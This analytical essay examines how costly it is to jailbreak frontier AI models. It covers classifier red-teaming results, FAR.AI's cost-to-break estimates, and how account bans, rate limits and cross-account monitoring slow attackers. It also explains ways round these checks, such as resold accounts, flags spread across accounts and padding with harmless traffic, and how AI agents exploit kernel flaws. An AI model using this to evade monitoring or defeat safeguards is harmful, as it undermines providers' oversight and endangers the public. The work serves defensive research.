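Developers often test a model's refusals by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests in various wordings and counting the harmful answers. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the model and its filter. A developer who tries 1,000 wordings has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and could truthfully report that every attack failed. But an attacker who makes 10,000 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

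If n independent attempts to defeat a model all fail, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. At that confidence level, 1,000 failed attempts rule out success rates above about 1 in 333. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failed attempts.

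This calculation also assumes that attackers choose their wordings the way the tester did. They probably won't, because many test sets consist of published jailbreaks that developers have had time to train their models against. A good score on such a set may show only that the model resists those jailbreaks.

### Attackers who learn from failure

People searching for a jailbreak can learn from failed tries, so it is a poor model to treat their tries as independent. Suppose a jailbreak has to get four choices right, with ten options for each. Someone working through the 10,000 combinations without feedback will need about 5,000 tries on average. If each failure shows whether one particular choice was right, the searcher can settle the choices one at a time and never needs more than 40 tries. Chatbots don't give such clear feedback, but a partly helpful answer can show that an attempt was close.

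The networking company Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation, in which the attacker can react to each answer. Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 2.19 per cent of the single messages and 11.16 per cent of the conversations. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.74 to 24.68 per cent. But all three Amazon models among the 15 Cisco tested failed less often in conversations.

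*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) provides better evidence. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in material a model reads for its user). For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

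For each defence, the team picked the kind of attack it thought most likely to work. Some were programs that propose attempts, score them and use the best to produce new ones. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences mark or repeat text in the prompt so that the model sticks to its user's task. Stock attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time. After an automated search had improved the attacks, they succeeded against both defences more than 95 per cent of the time. Contest participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. The same types of attack worked on models with and without prompt-based defences, which suggests that these defences blocked the benchmark's examples without making the models much more robust.

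Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computation breaking it would take. They also tested each defence separately, whereas commercial providers usually combine several. Their results are strong evidence that a near-zero failure rate on a fixed test means little, but much weaker evidence about how much computation it would take to break a commercial model.

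### How much harder have jailbreaks become?

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this kind of testing, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that someone can use repeatedly to get harmful, accurate information. It is far more useful than a trick that produces one bad answer, because a serious attack may require help with many steps.

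But these jailbreaks are getting harder to find. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. Biology is among the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI found that safeguards vary hugely between providers and types of request.

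A 40-fold increase is equivalent to a little over five bits of entropy. That is a large gain against human attackers, but an agent that could do the same work for a fortieth of an expert's price would cancel it. AISI measured expert time, so we can't tell from its figure how much of the gain would remain against automated agents.

Anthropic has published more detail about its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. They are trained on artificial examples based on a "constitution", written rules on what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but used 23.7 per cent more computation and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. Participants in a bug bounty programme, which paid people to break the system, found one universal jailbreak.

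In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the use of separate filters for questions and answers. They replaced the pair with a single filter that reads each answer together with its question. To save money, they then had a small filter screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a probe of the model's internal activity does the first screening, much as in the cyber filter that Anthropic later built for Fable 5.

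Red-teamers tried to get models behind each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues recorded a high-risk flaw when an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Attempts per flaw | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
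|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | None |

Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final version. It refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests in a month of real traffic, so Anthropic did not improve security simply by blocking more. It adds only about 1 per cent to computing costs.

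A system can have universal jailbreaks even if a large bounty programme finds none. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-filter version without finding one, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version faced about a third as many attempts, so it may well have universal jailbreaks that nobody found.

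The numbers of flaws are also small. If the final version had been no better than the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards during the series of tests. The filters probably did improve, since each change to them addressed a known weakness, but the counts alone don't prove it.

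At a tenth of a cent each, 198,000 attempts would cost $198. At $100 an hour, 1,700 hours of expert work would cost $170,000. Nearly all of the cost was therefore the time people spent thinking of what to try and studying the results. How well these filters withstand cheap agents depends mainly on whether agents can do that work.

### What it cost to break four models

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking leading models from four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

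Timm and colleagues saved money by testing in stages. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in at least one domain.

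When the team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of the chemical and explosive requests. The random combinations did much better than repeating the request against two of the models. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini.

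With the same components, the expert raised the share of universal combinations from 6.3 to 77 per cent for Grok and from 1.8 to 46 per cent for Gemini, which shows that p depends on the searcher. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

FAR.AI's headline prices of 58 dollars for Grok and 278 for Gemini are averages. Timm and colleagues divided the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that the whole search cost about 3,700 dollars for Grok and 5,000 for Gemini.

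The team also estimated what an attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak in a given domain and confirm that it works reliably. This estimate treats near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. In the domains where the random search succeeded, it ranges from 102 to 206 dollars for Grok and from 307 to 581 for Gemini. It can be much higher than the average price. In the cyber domain, Grok's average is 24 dollars and the stricter estimate is 206, though almost any attacker could afford either.

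FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok. It describes the 58 dollars as enough for an attack that got harmful information in every domain tested. In the technical report, a jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

However, that biological result may be too favourable to Grok. The automatic scorer missed a third of the biological answers that human reviewers judged harmful. If it missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. Passing was possible, since ten jailbreaks did so against the older Grok 4.3, but a zero in biology is less reassuring than a zero in the cyber domain, where the scorer missed 11 per cent of harmful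 answers.

### What it means that two models held

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that no tested combination reached the threshold in any domain. By the 3/n rule, finding no universal combination among 1,000 random ones shows that fewer than about 1 in 333 are universal. If 1 in 10,000 were universal, the full collection would contain more than 10,000 of them, and the random test would have missed them all about 90 per cent of the time. The expert's 500 failed attempts make this less likely, because the expert's choices did much better than random ones against Grok and Gemini.

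For the two models that withstood their attacks, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI are 95 per cent confident that an attacker using their method would need to spend at least 14,200 dollars to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be nothing to find. The figure is the same for both models in all five domains, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects how much FAR.AI tested more than how strong any one model is.

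The words "using their method" matter most because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Running those attacks against every request would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave also says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

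The leaderboard is therefore a very large fixed test, with the same weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in smaller ones. It gives good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break, since a few hundred dollars and mostly public ideas were enough. It gives much weaker evidence about the two models that resisted attack, and according to the announcement, their result is "not a certificate of safety".

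FAR.AI promised to test new models as they came out, but it does not appear to have published results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The older results may not hold for these models, since a newer model can be easier to break. In the random search, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both fixed and multi-turn jailbreak tests, but a developer's tests of its own model can't replace an independent comparison of rival models under the same attacks.

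### One jailbreak and a new filter

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added a cyber filter in response to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned to users on 1 July.

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. As a safety margin, its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only these. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered Amazon's jailbreak minor. In one case the jailbreak got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

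The new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report 99 per cent of the time, so repeated attempts could still get some answers through, although Anthropic says these may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The rate applies only to that technique, which an attacker can change. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the old ones had let Amazon's technique through.

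When the government first imposed its export controls, Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak should not be enough to force a recall, and that such a standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI's record supports this, since every system it had tested by the end of 2025 would have failed a rule that allowed no jailbreaks. But a more lenient rule needs an agreed definition of a serious jailbreak, and people can disagree even about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic rejected the claim.

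### What a price leaves out

A cost-to-break figure estimates what a particular searcher, with particular tools, would pay to find a jailbreak for a particular model. It is useful for comparing models and for checking whether a new filter has made search more expensive, but it doesn't measure how much harm the jailbreak could do.

The harm from a jailbreak depends partly on what attackers can already do without the model. Anthropic's draft severity scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now get the lowest rating, even if the model's answer and the effort needed to find the jailbreak were unchanged, because every scanner detects the flaw.

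A price also doesn't show whether the answers are correct. FAR.AI scored answers for relevance and detail but not accuracy, and jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3 per cent under one jailbreak and 49 per cent under another. Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

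The price also covers only the first search. Once somebody posts a jailbreak, others can reuse it for almost nothing. However, FAR.AI's prices cover only computing for an attacker who already has its toolkit, which took skilled people time to build. They leave out the risk of getting caught, and an automated search that is cheap to run can still trigger many flags.

An attacker can also switch to another model. If Fable 5 refuses to help but Grok 4.5 can do the same job, Fable 5's filters offer little protection to the public. Filters matter most for tasks that only the strongest models can do, so those models need the best filters.

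In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei explained that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

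This reasoning makes sense even if the filters were no worse than before. If a jailbreak of the new model is worth ten times as much to an attacker as one of the old model, finding it has to cost ten times as much to deter the same people. In his explanation, Amodei gives no failure rate or cost of breaking the filters that would meet the standard, so outsiders can't judge how far the filters fell short.

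## Which limits still bind an attacker with cheap computing?

FAR.AI's prices for breaking a model cover only what an attacker pays for computing. But anyone looking for a jailbreak in a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's servers, has to send every attempt to the provider. The search uses up accounts and sometimes identities, and it has to succeed before somebody notices. Cheap computing doesn't give the attacker more accounts, identities or time, and the provider has some control over how much of each the attacker gets.

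According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), an automated search defeated leading filters for a few hundred dollars, but the search took hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary attacker would probably have had to keep replacing banned accounts, and the price doesn't include that cost.

### Limits on speed

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. Suppose a search needs 500,000 requests and the provider allows each account 1,000 a day. The search takes 500 days with one account but only one day with 500 accounts. A rate limit therefore delays an attacker only if accounts are hard to get.

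A limit on requests also delays honest customers. A company using a model to read 50,000 contracts overnight looks much like an attacker running an exhaustive search if the provider counts only requests. The provider can raise the limit for customers with a long record of ordinary use, though this gives attackers more reason to steal or buy old accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, apparently to share the load and avoid detection.

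Most of the requests these companies sent to copy Claude's abilities would have looked harmless individually. Someone searching for a jailbreak sends requests that a filter is likely to flag, so the provider can also count flagged requests.

### A hypothetical search with 100,000 flags

If a search triggers 100,000 flags before it finds a jailbreak, and the provider closes each account after 50, the search uses up 2,000 accounts. How much this protects the model depends on what an account costs and whether the provider adds up flags across accounts.

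| Provider's policy | Price of an account | Accounts closed | Cost of replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes accounts after 50 flags | $500 | 2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Closes accounts after 50 flags | $20 | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Closes accounts after 50 flags | 10 cents | 2,000 | $200 |
| Blocks flagged requests without counting them | Any | None | Nothing |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. If the flag count resets each day, an attacker can spread all the flags across 100 accounts over three weeks without losing an account, so the provider should count flags over a longer period.

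The number of payment cards an attacker needs also depends on whether the provider links accounts. Suppose the attacker opens 20 accounts with each card. If the provider judges every account separately, 100 cards are enough for the whole search. If it adds up the flags for each card and closes all 20 accounts when they reach 50, the attacker needs 2,000 cards. In a statement reposted in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

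Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that bans don't yet provide much assurance, because people can make new accounts or buy them from resellers. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new ones replacing those it banned. Gleave suggested requiring a deposit of, say, 500 dollars before an account can use the latest model. In the example, that would raise the cost of the search to about a million dollars without requiring anyone to show a passport. But it would keep out students and hobbyists who can't spare 500 dollars, and a user banned by mistake might have to fight to get the money back.

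### When honest users lose their accounts

A fixed limit on the number of flagged requests would penalise large honest customers. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused about 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. At that rate, an honest company would collect 50 flags in 100,000 requests, and a popular app might send that many in a day. The provider can avoid this by measuring the share of an account's requests that are flagged instead of the number. An attacker could try to lower that share by adding harmless requests, but bringing 100,000 flags down to 0.05 per cent of traffic would take 200 million requests, which would cost 200,000 dollars even at a tenth of a cent each. An attacker who resells access can do this more cheaply, because ordinary customers send the harmless requests and pay for them.

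Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives some idea of how many accounts providers close. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Appeals rose from 52,000 to 398,000, and overturned bans from 1,700 to 42,000. Appeals came to about 3.5 per cent of bans in both periods, but the share that succeeded rose from about 3 to 11 per cent.

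Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Some people banned by mistake probably never appealed. The totals are also a poor measure of jailbreaks, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban.

One reader of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an Alignment Forum post, objected that a customer banned from a biology service by mistake would choose a competitor with weaker safeguards, and might even pay more for it. If enough customers do this, careful providers lose business.

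Bans also threaten people who test safeguards to improve them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. They add that the legal protections for people who report ordinary software flaws may not cover jailbreaks. A provider that closes accounts more readily therefore needs to give independent testers a way to register, or it may hear about fewer jailbreaks.

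### Looking across accounts

An ordinary filter checks one request at a time. UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. This can work even when each request looks innocent and each account stays within its limits.

Anthropic's investigation shows which signals such monitoring can use. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, an ordinary request, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Shared payment methods, matching timing, internet addresses and other technical details helped Anthropic link the accounts and, it says, trace them to particular companies. Anthropic made this attribution itself and competes with these companies, but it reports that industry partners saw some of the same activity on their platforms.

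The monitoring was slow relative to a jailbreak search. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the campaign produced more than 13 million exchanges in all. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. If a provider takes a million requests to notice a pattern, a search that needs 500,000 will already be over. Rate limits and monitoring work best together because slowing the search gives the provider more time to notice it.

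A provider also sees only its own traffic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker who tries several models in turn and must find a weak one before security staff notice the attempts. Each company may see only a small share of those attempts. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, which could help them recognise the same attacker.

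This monitoring takes away some of honest users' privacy. The provider has to keep records long enough to compare them, and some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may have good reasons to want their requests deleted at once. OpenAI warns in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may restrict its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain. It has a similar concern about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may not know who the user is or what the request is for.

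### Checking who the user is

Identity checks try to count people instead of accounts. Anyone can open 20 accounts with 20 email addresses, but few people have 20 passports.

In April 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that Anthropic would start asking some users for government identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, student cards and digital driving licences. Persona, an outside company, collects the document and a selfie and holds them for as long as Anthropic decides. OpenAI also occasionally asks for a government document, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions.

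An identity check is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. Some people have no suitable document, and others have reason to fear that a leak would connect their name to what they asked a chatbot. People also can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password. It would make more sense to check identity only for the few abilities that could do serious harm, but both companies give broader reasons for their checks. Anthropic, as quoted by TechRadar, cites routine integrity checks and legal obligations, and OpenAI says it needs to confirm that people are eligible to use its services.

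The check also identifies the person who opened the account, but someone else may be using it. Gleave remarked that Anthropic had stopped people in China from creating Claude accounts, but that everyone he knows there has one. Resellers could pay people to pass an identity check and hand over the account. The provider can still ban that person permanently, so each replacement account requires another willing person or another stolen identity. That should cost more than another email address, though none of these companies says how much more.

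Thieves can also take over an approved account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme have had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device or return to standard access. This makes an account much harder to steal remotely, but a member can still lend someone the device.

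### Vetted access for sensitive work

A request to find weaknesses in a program could come from its owner or from an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges this, and that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered legitimate security work. OpenAI responded by refusing less often when it knew more about the user. By April it was expanding the Trusted Access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

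OpenAI now calls its access tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Individuals can apply for Blue, which reduces refusals on some models for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Red covers more advanced testing and is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. A large contract doesn't guarantee any of these approvals.

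Vetting limits who can ask, and for what purpose, so someone who hasn't been vetted gains nothing by asking more often. It also lets the provider set stricter filters for everyone else, because legitimate specialists can get access through vetting. Specialists who don't fit the categories are at a disadvantage. A skilled researcher who works alone can't apply for Red, however good their record, and a small firm may lose days waiting for approval that its attackers don't need.

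Approved users can misuse their access or pass it on, much as a contractor's access apparently helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview. OpenAI forbids resale and allows customers to test only systems they own or have permission to test. It can't easily confirm that permission from a request, so the testing rule depends largely on customers' honesty and their fear of losing access. Some of its other measures are stricter. Reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests from programs only if they come from approved network addresses. Some safeguards apply even to Red customers.

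### What a minimum standard leaves out

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, says that no known or easily discovered example of a set of common jailbreaks should reliably get a model to give dangerous, usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but that failing it means the developer has left out defences its competitors already use.

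They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering questions and answers separately, training the model to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and testing jailbreaks in combination. They want filters to consider the whole conversation, since a user can spread a harmful request over several messages. But none of their main recommendations is to count failures across accounts, and their cost estimates leave out the expense of replacing closed accounts.

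That omission can matter a lot. The attacker in their estimate first tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, then confirms a promising one on about a hundred more. Screening 1,000 candidates takes 8,000 requests. If every request raised a flag and the provider closed accounts after 50 flags, the attacker would lose 160 accounts. At 20 dollars each, these accounts would add 3,200 dollars to the cost of the attack. With Gleave's deposit, they would add 80,000 dollars, several times FAR.AI's minimum of 14,200 dollars for attacking the two strongest models.

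Account limits protect a weakly defended model much less. When most of an expert's combinations work, as they did against Grok 4.5, the expert may need to try only one or two. A jailbreak that works on about three quarters of 100 confirming requests fails only about 25 times, too few to close even one account under the 50-flag rule. Counting failures protects a model only if its other safeguards make attackers fail often. It also does nothing against someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum, since that person doesn't need to search.

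For this reason, FAR.AI's standard is a sensible first requirement, but it covers only fixed attacks. A developer that meets it still needs to find out how many times an adaptive attacker can fail before losing access, and could publish that number alongside the cost of computing.

### Traps for agents

Defenders can also make searching risky for an intruder by planting honey-tokens, which are items, such as fake passwords, that nobody has an honest reason to use. If someone tries one, the defender knows there is an intruder.

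Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky adapted this idea to agents in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a 2025 paper for the USENIX Security conference. They developed 15 techniques that exploit weaknesses such as an agent's limited memory to mislead it, expose it or trap it in pointless work. Most don't rely on giving the agent hidden instructions. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines they were tried on, and the team released a free tool that plants them automatically.

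Secret addresses and honey-tokens (decoys that set off an alarm when touched) both depend on the attacker not knowing where they are. An agent that searches patiently is more likely to find a secret address, but also more likely to touch a honey-token. If each step through a network has a 1 per cent chance of touching one, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of setting off an alarm within 100 steps and a 99 per cent chance within 500.

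In the earlier example, an unreleased model's address is one of 6,000 likely names. The company could set up 60 of the other names as decoys that alert its staff. Someone guessing in random order would hit a decoy after about 100 tries on average, and would have a 1 in 61 chance of reaching the real address first. An insider who knows the exact name could still go straight to it, so the model also needs a login.

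Decoys hardly affect honest users, who have no reason to touch them, though a company's own security scans may set off false alarms. They fail if nobody responds to the alarm or if the agent learns to recognise them. Techniques that exploit a particular model's weaknesses, like Elastic's scrambling, may stop working when a better model comes out. A fake password should keep working for longer, since it only has to look real. The results on 11 practice machines are encouraging, but they come from 2025, and newer agents may be more careful.

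Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also showed that a trap can get an agent to run untrusted code, which might give the defender access to the attacker's computer. Companies should be very wary of doing this, because attackers often work from machines they have already broken into, and the defender could end up breaking into another victim's computer.

### Models that run on the attacker's own machine

All the limits on accounts require a provider that sees the attempts. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no such provider, so nobody can count the attempts, slow them down or close the account. The user can also remove any filter that came with the model. Even if the developer learns of a dangerous jailbreak, it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

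Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Timm and colleagues tested only hosted models, partly because someone who has a model's weights can interfere directly with how it produces an answer. Their minimum standard therefore does not establish whether the best downloadable models are safe.

Downloadable models also weaken the limits on other kinds of search. When someone uses a hosted agent to look for flaws in a program, the provider can see what they are doing. If they run a downloaded agent on their own copy of the program, nobody else sees anything until they attack a real system, where a decoy or an alert administrator may still catch them.

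Account limits on a hosted model are most useful against attacks that no downloadable model can carry out, because an attacker whose downloadable model is good enough has no need to risk an account on a better one. OpenAI expected hosted models' lead in cyber abilities to be temporary, predicting in February 2026 that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

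## Which barriers hold however long the search runs?

Someone who runs a downloaded model against their own copy of a program can fail as often as they like, because nobody counts their attempts. But more attempts won't get them past a hard barrier, such as a login that correctly demands a long random key. When Carlini and colleagues described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, they warned that defences which work mainly by making an attack tedious may become considerably weaker, because models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain important.

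They give two examples of hard barriers, both from operating systems. One is a rule, usually written W^X, that a program may write to a stretch of memory or run code from it, but not both, so an attacker who gets data into memory can't simply run it as code. The other is address randomisation, which puts parts of the system in unpredictable places in memory, though that sounds like the kind of hiding that agents have made nearly useless elsewhere.

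### Attacking Linux from outside and from inside

The best evidence for the distinction comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Mythos Preview found multiple flaws in it that let an attacker write to memory they shouldn't touch, many of them over a network. Yet after several thousand scans, the model had not turned any of the remote flaws into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's defence in depth, the several layers of protection an attacker has to beat.

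The results were very different for local attacks, in which the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and wants full control of it. The model produced nearly a dozen working examples, each combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. In a separate test, the researchers gave it 100 Linux kernel flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to gain extra privileges with them succeeded.

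An attacker has to combine flaws because a single flaw usually allows only one forbidden action, such as reading some of the kernel's memory or writing to it. With all the defences switched on, neither action is much use alone.

Multiple layers help less when the attacker can work on each one separately. If each of three layers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, an attacker who has to pass all three at once and learns nothing from failures has a one in a million chance per attempt. An attacker who can beat one layer, keep the result and move on to the next needs only about 300 tries. Someone with an account on the machine is closer to the second case, because they can run programs there and see what happens. Someone sending data from outside sees much less. This may explain why the local attacks succeeded and the remote ones didn't, although Carlini and colleagues don't say which layers stopped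 the remote attacks.

Browsers also have many layers of defense, but these did not always hold. In one case, the researchers worked with the model to chain browser flaws with a sandbox escape and an operating system flaw. The resulting web page let its owner write directly to the kernel of any visitor's computer.

The remote Linux result also covers only one model, Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardened network, but the next OpenAI model did so on every completed run, so several thousand fruitless scans by Mythos Preview are weak evidence about its successors.

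### Why a random location differs from an unlisted address

Each time a computer starts, Linux can load its kernel at a random place in memory. An attacker who can exploit a flaw to write anywhere in memory then doesn't know what they are overwriting. An unlisted web address protects an AI service in the same way, by hiding its location.

Randomizing the kernel's location works better than giving an unreleased model a guessable address, but not because there are more possible locations. If the kernel could start in 512 places, its position would have nine bits of entropy. The model's address in the earlier example had 6,000 possibilities, and a program could try them all in ten minutes.

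A program that guesses a wrong web address gets an error and tries the next one, but a wrong guess about kernel memory will often crash the machine. If every wrong guess crashed the machine and each restart took two minutes, an attacker would need an average of 512 crashes, or about 17 hours, to guess correctly. Most administrators would notice well before then.

Choosing a new position at every start only doubles the average number of blind guesses an attacker needs, from about 256 to 512. Its main value is that what an attacker learns about one machine is no use on another, or on the same machine after a restart. By contrast, the address of an AI service may stay the same for months and is the same for every user.

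Still, a barrier that an attacker can beat with 512 tries isn't strictly a hard one. It is friction with a heavy penalty for failure. If a service restarted by itself within a second and nobody read the crash records, only ordinary friction would remain, and 512 crashes would take less than nine minutes. Carlini and colleagues are right to recommend address randomisation, but calling it a "hard barrier" overstates its strength.

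A leak defeats kernel address randomisation without any guessing. Linux normally shifts the main body of the kernel by a single random distance, so an attacker who learns where one piece is can work out where the rest is. A flaw that lets someone read kernel memory may reveal this, and Mythos Preview found one flaw for reading and another for writing. It also found a case where the kernel exposes one of its own addresses to ordinary programs by design. Agents already do this kind of search cheaply, so randomisation forces an attacker to find a second flaw but doesn't end the search.

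Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, another operating system, and within several hours had an attack that could give anyone on the internet full control of an affected file server. The attack didn't need a second flaw, because FreeBSD did not randomise the kernel's position, and another common protection, a random marker that reveals when data has overrun its space, didn't cover the faulty function. One remaining check relied on numbers with about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The model didn't have to guess them, because some servers gave strangers most of the information needed to calculate them.

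The comparison shows how quickly an agent can exploit a missing layer of defence. It doesn't prove that randomisation protected Linux, because Linux and FreeBSD differ in many other ways and the flaws were different too.

### Barriers around an AI service

For an AI service, the most important barrier is an authentication check on every request. The server accepts a request only if it includes a key belonging to a customer who may use that particular model. The check has to cover every endpoint that does anything valuable, and apparently it didn't on Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform.

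Attackers can also trick people into handing over their passwords, and AI makes it easy to write convincing messages. The security firm TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* argues that training staff to spot such messages becomes less effective as the writing improves, but that some technical controls don't. For example, a login device that follows the FIDO2 standard responds only to the genuine website, so a user can believe a fake message and still have nothing useful to give the attacker.

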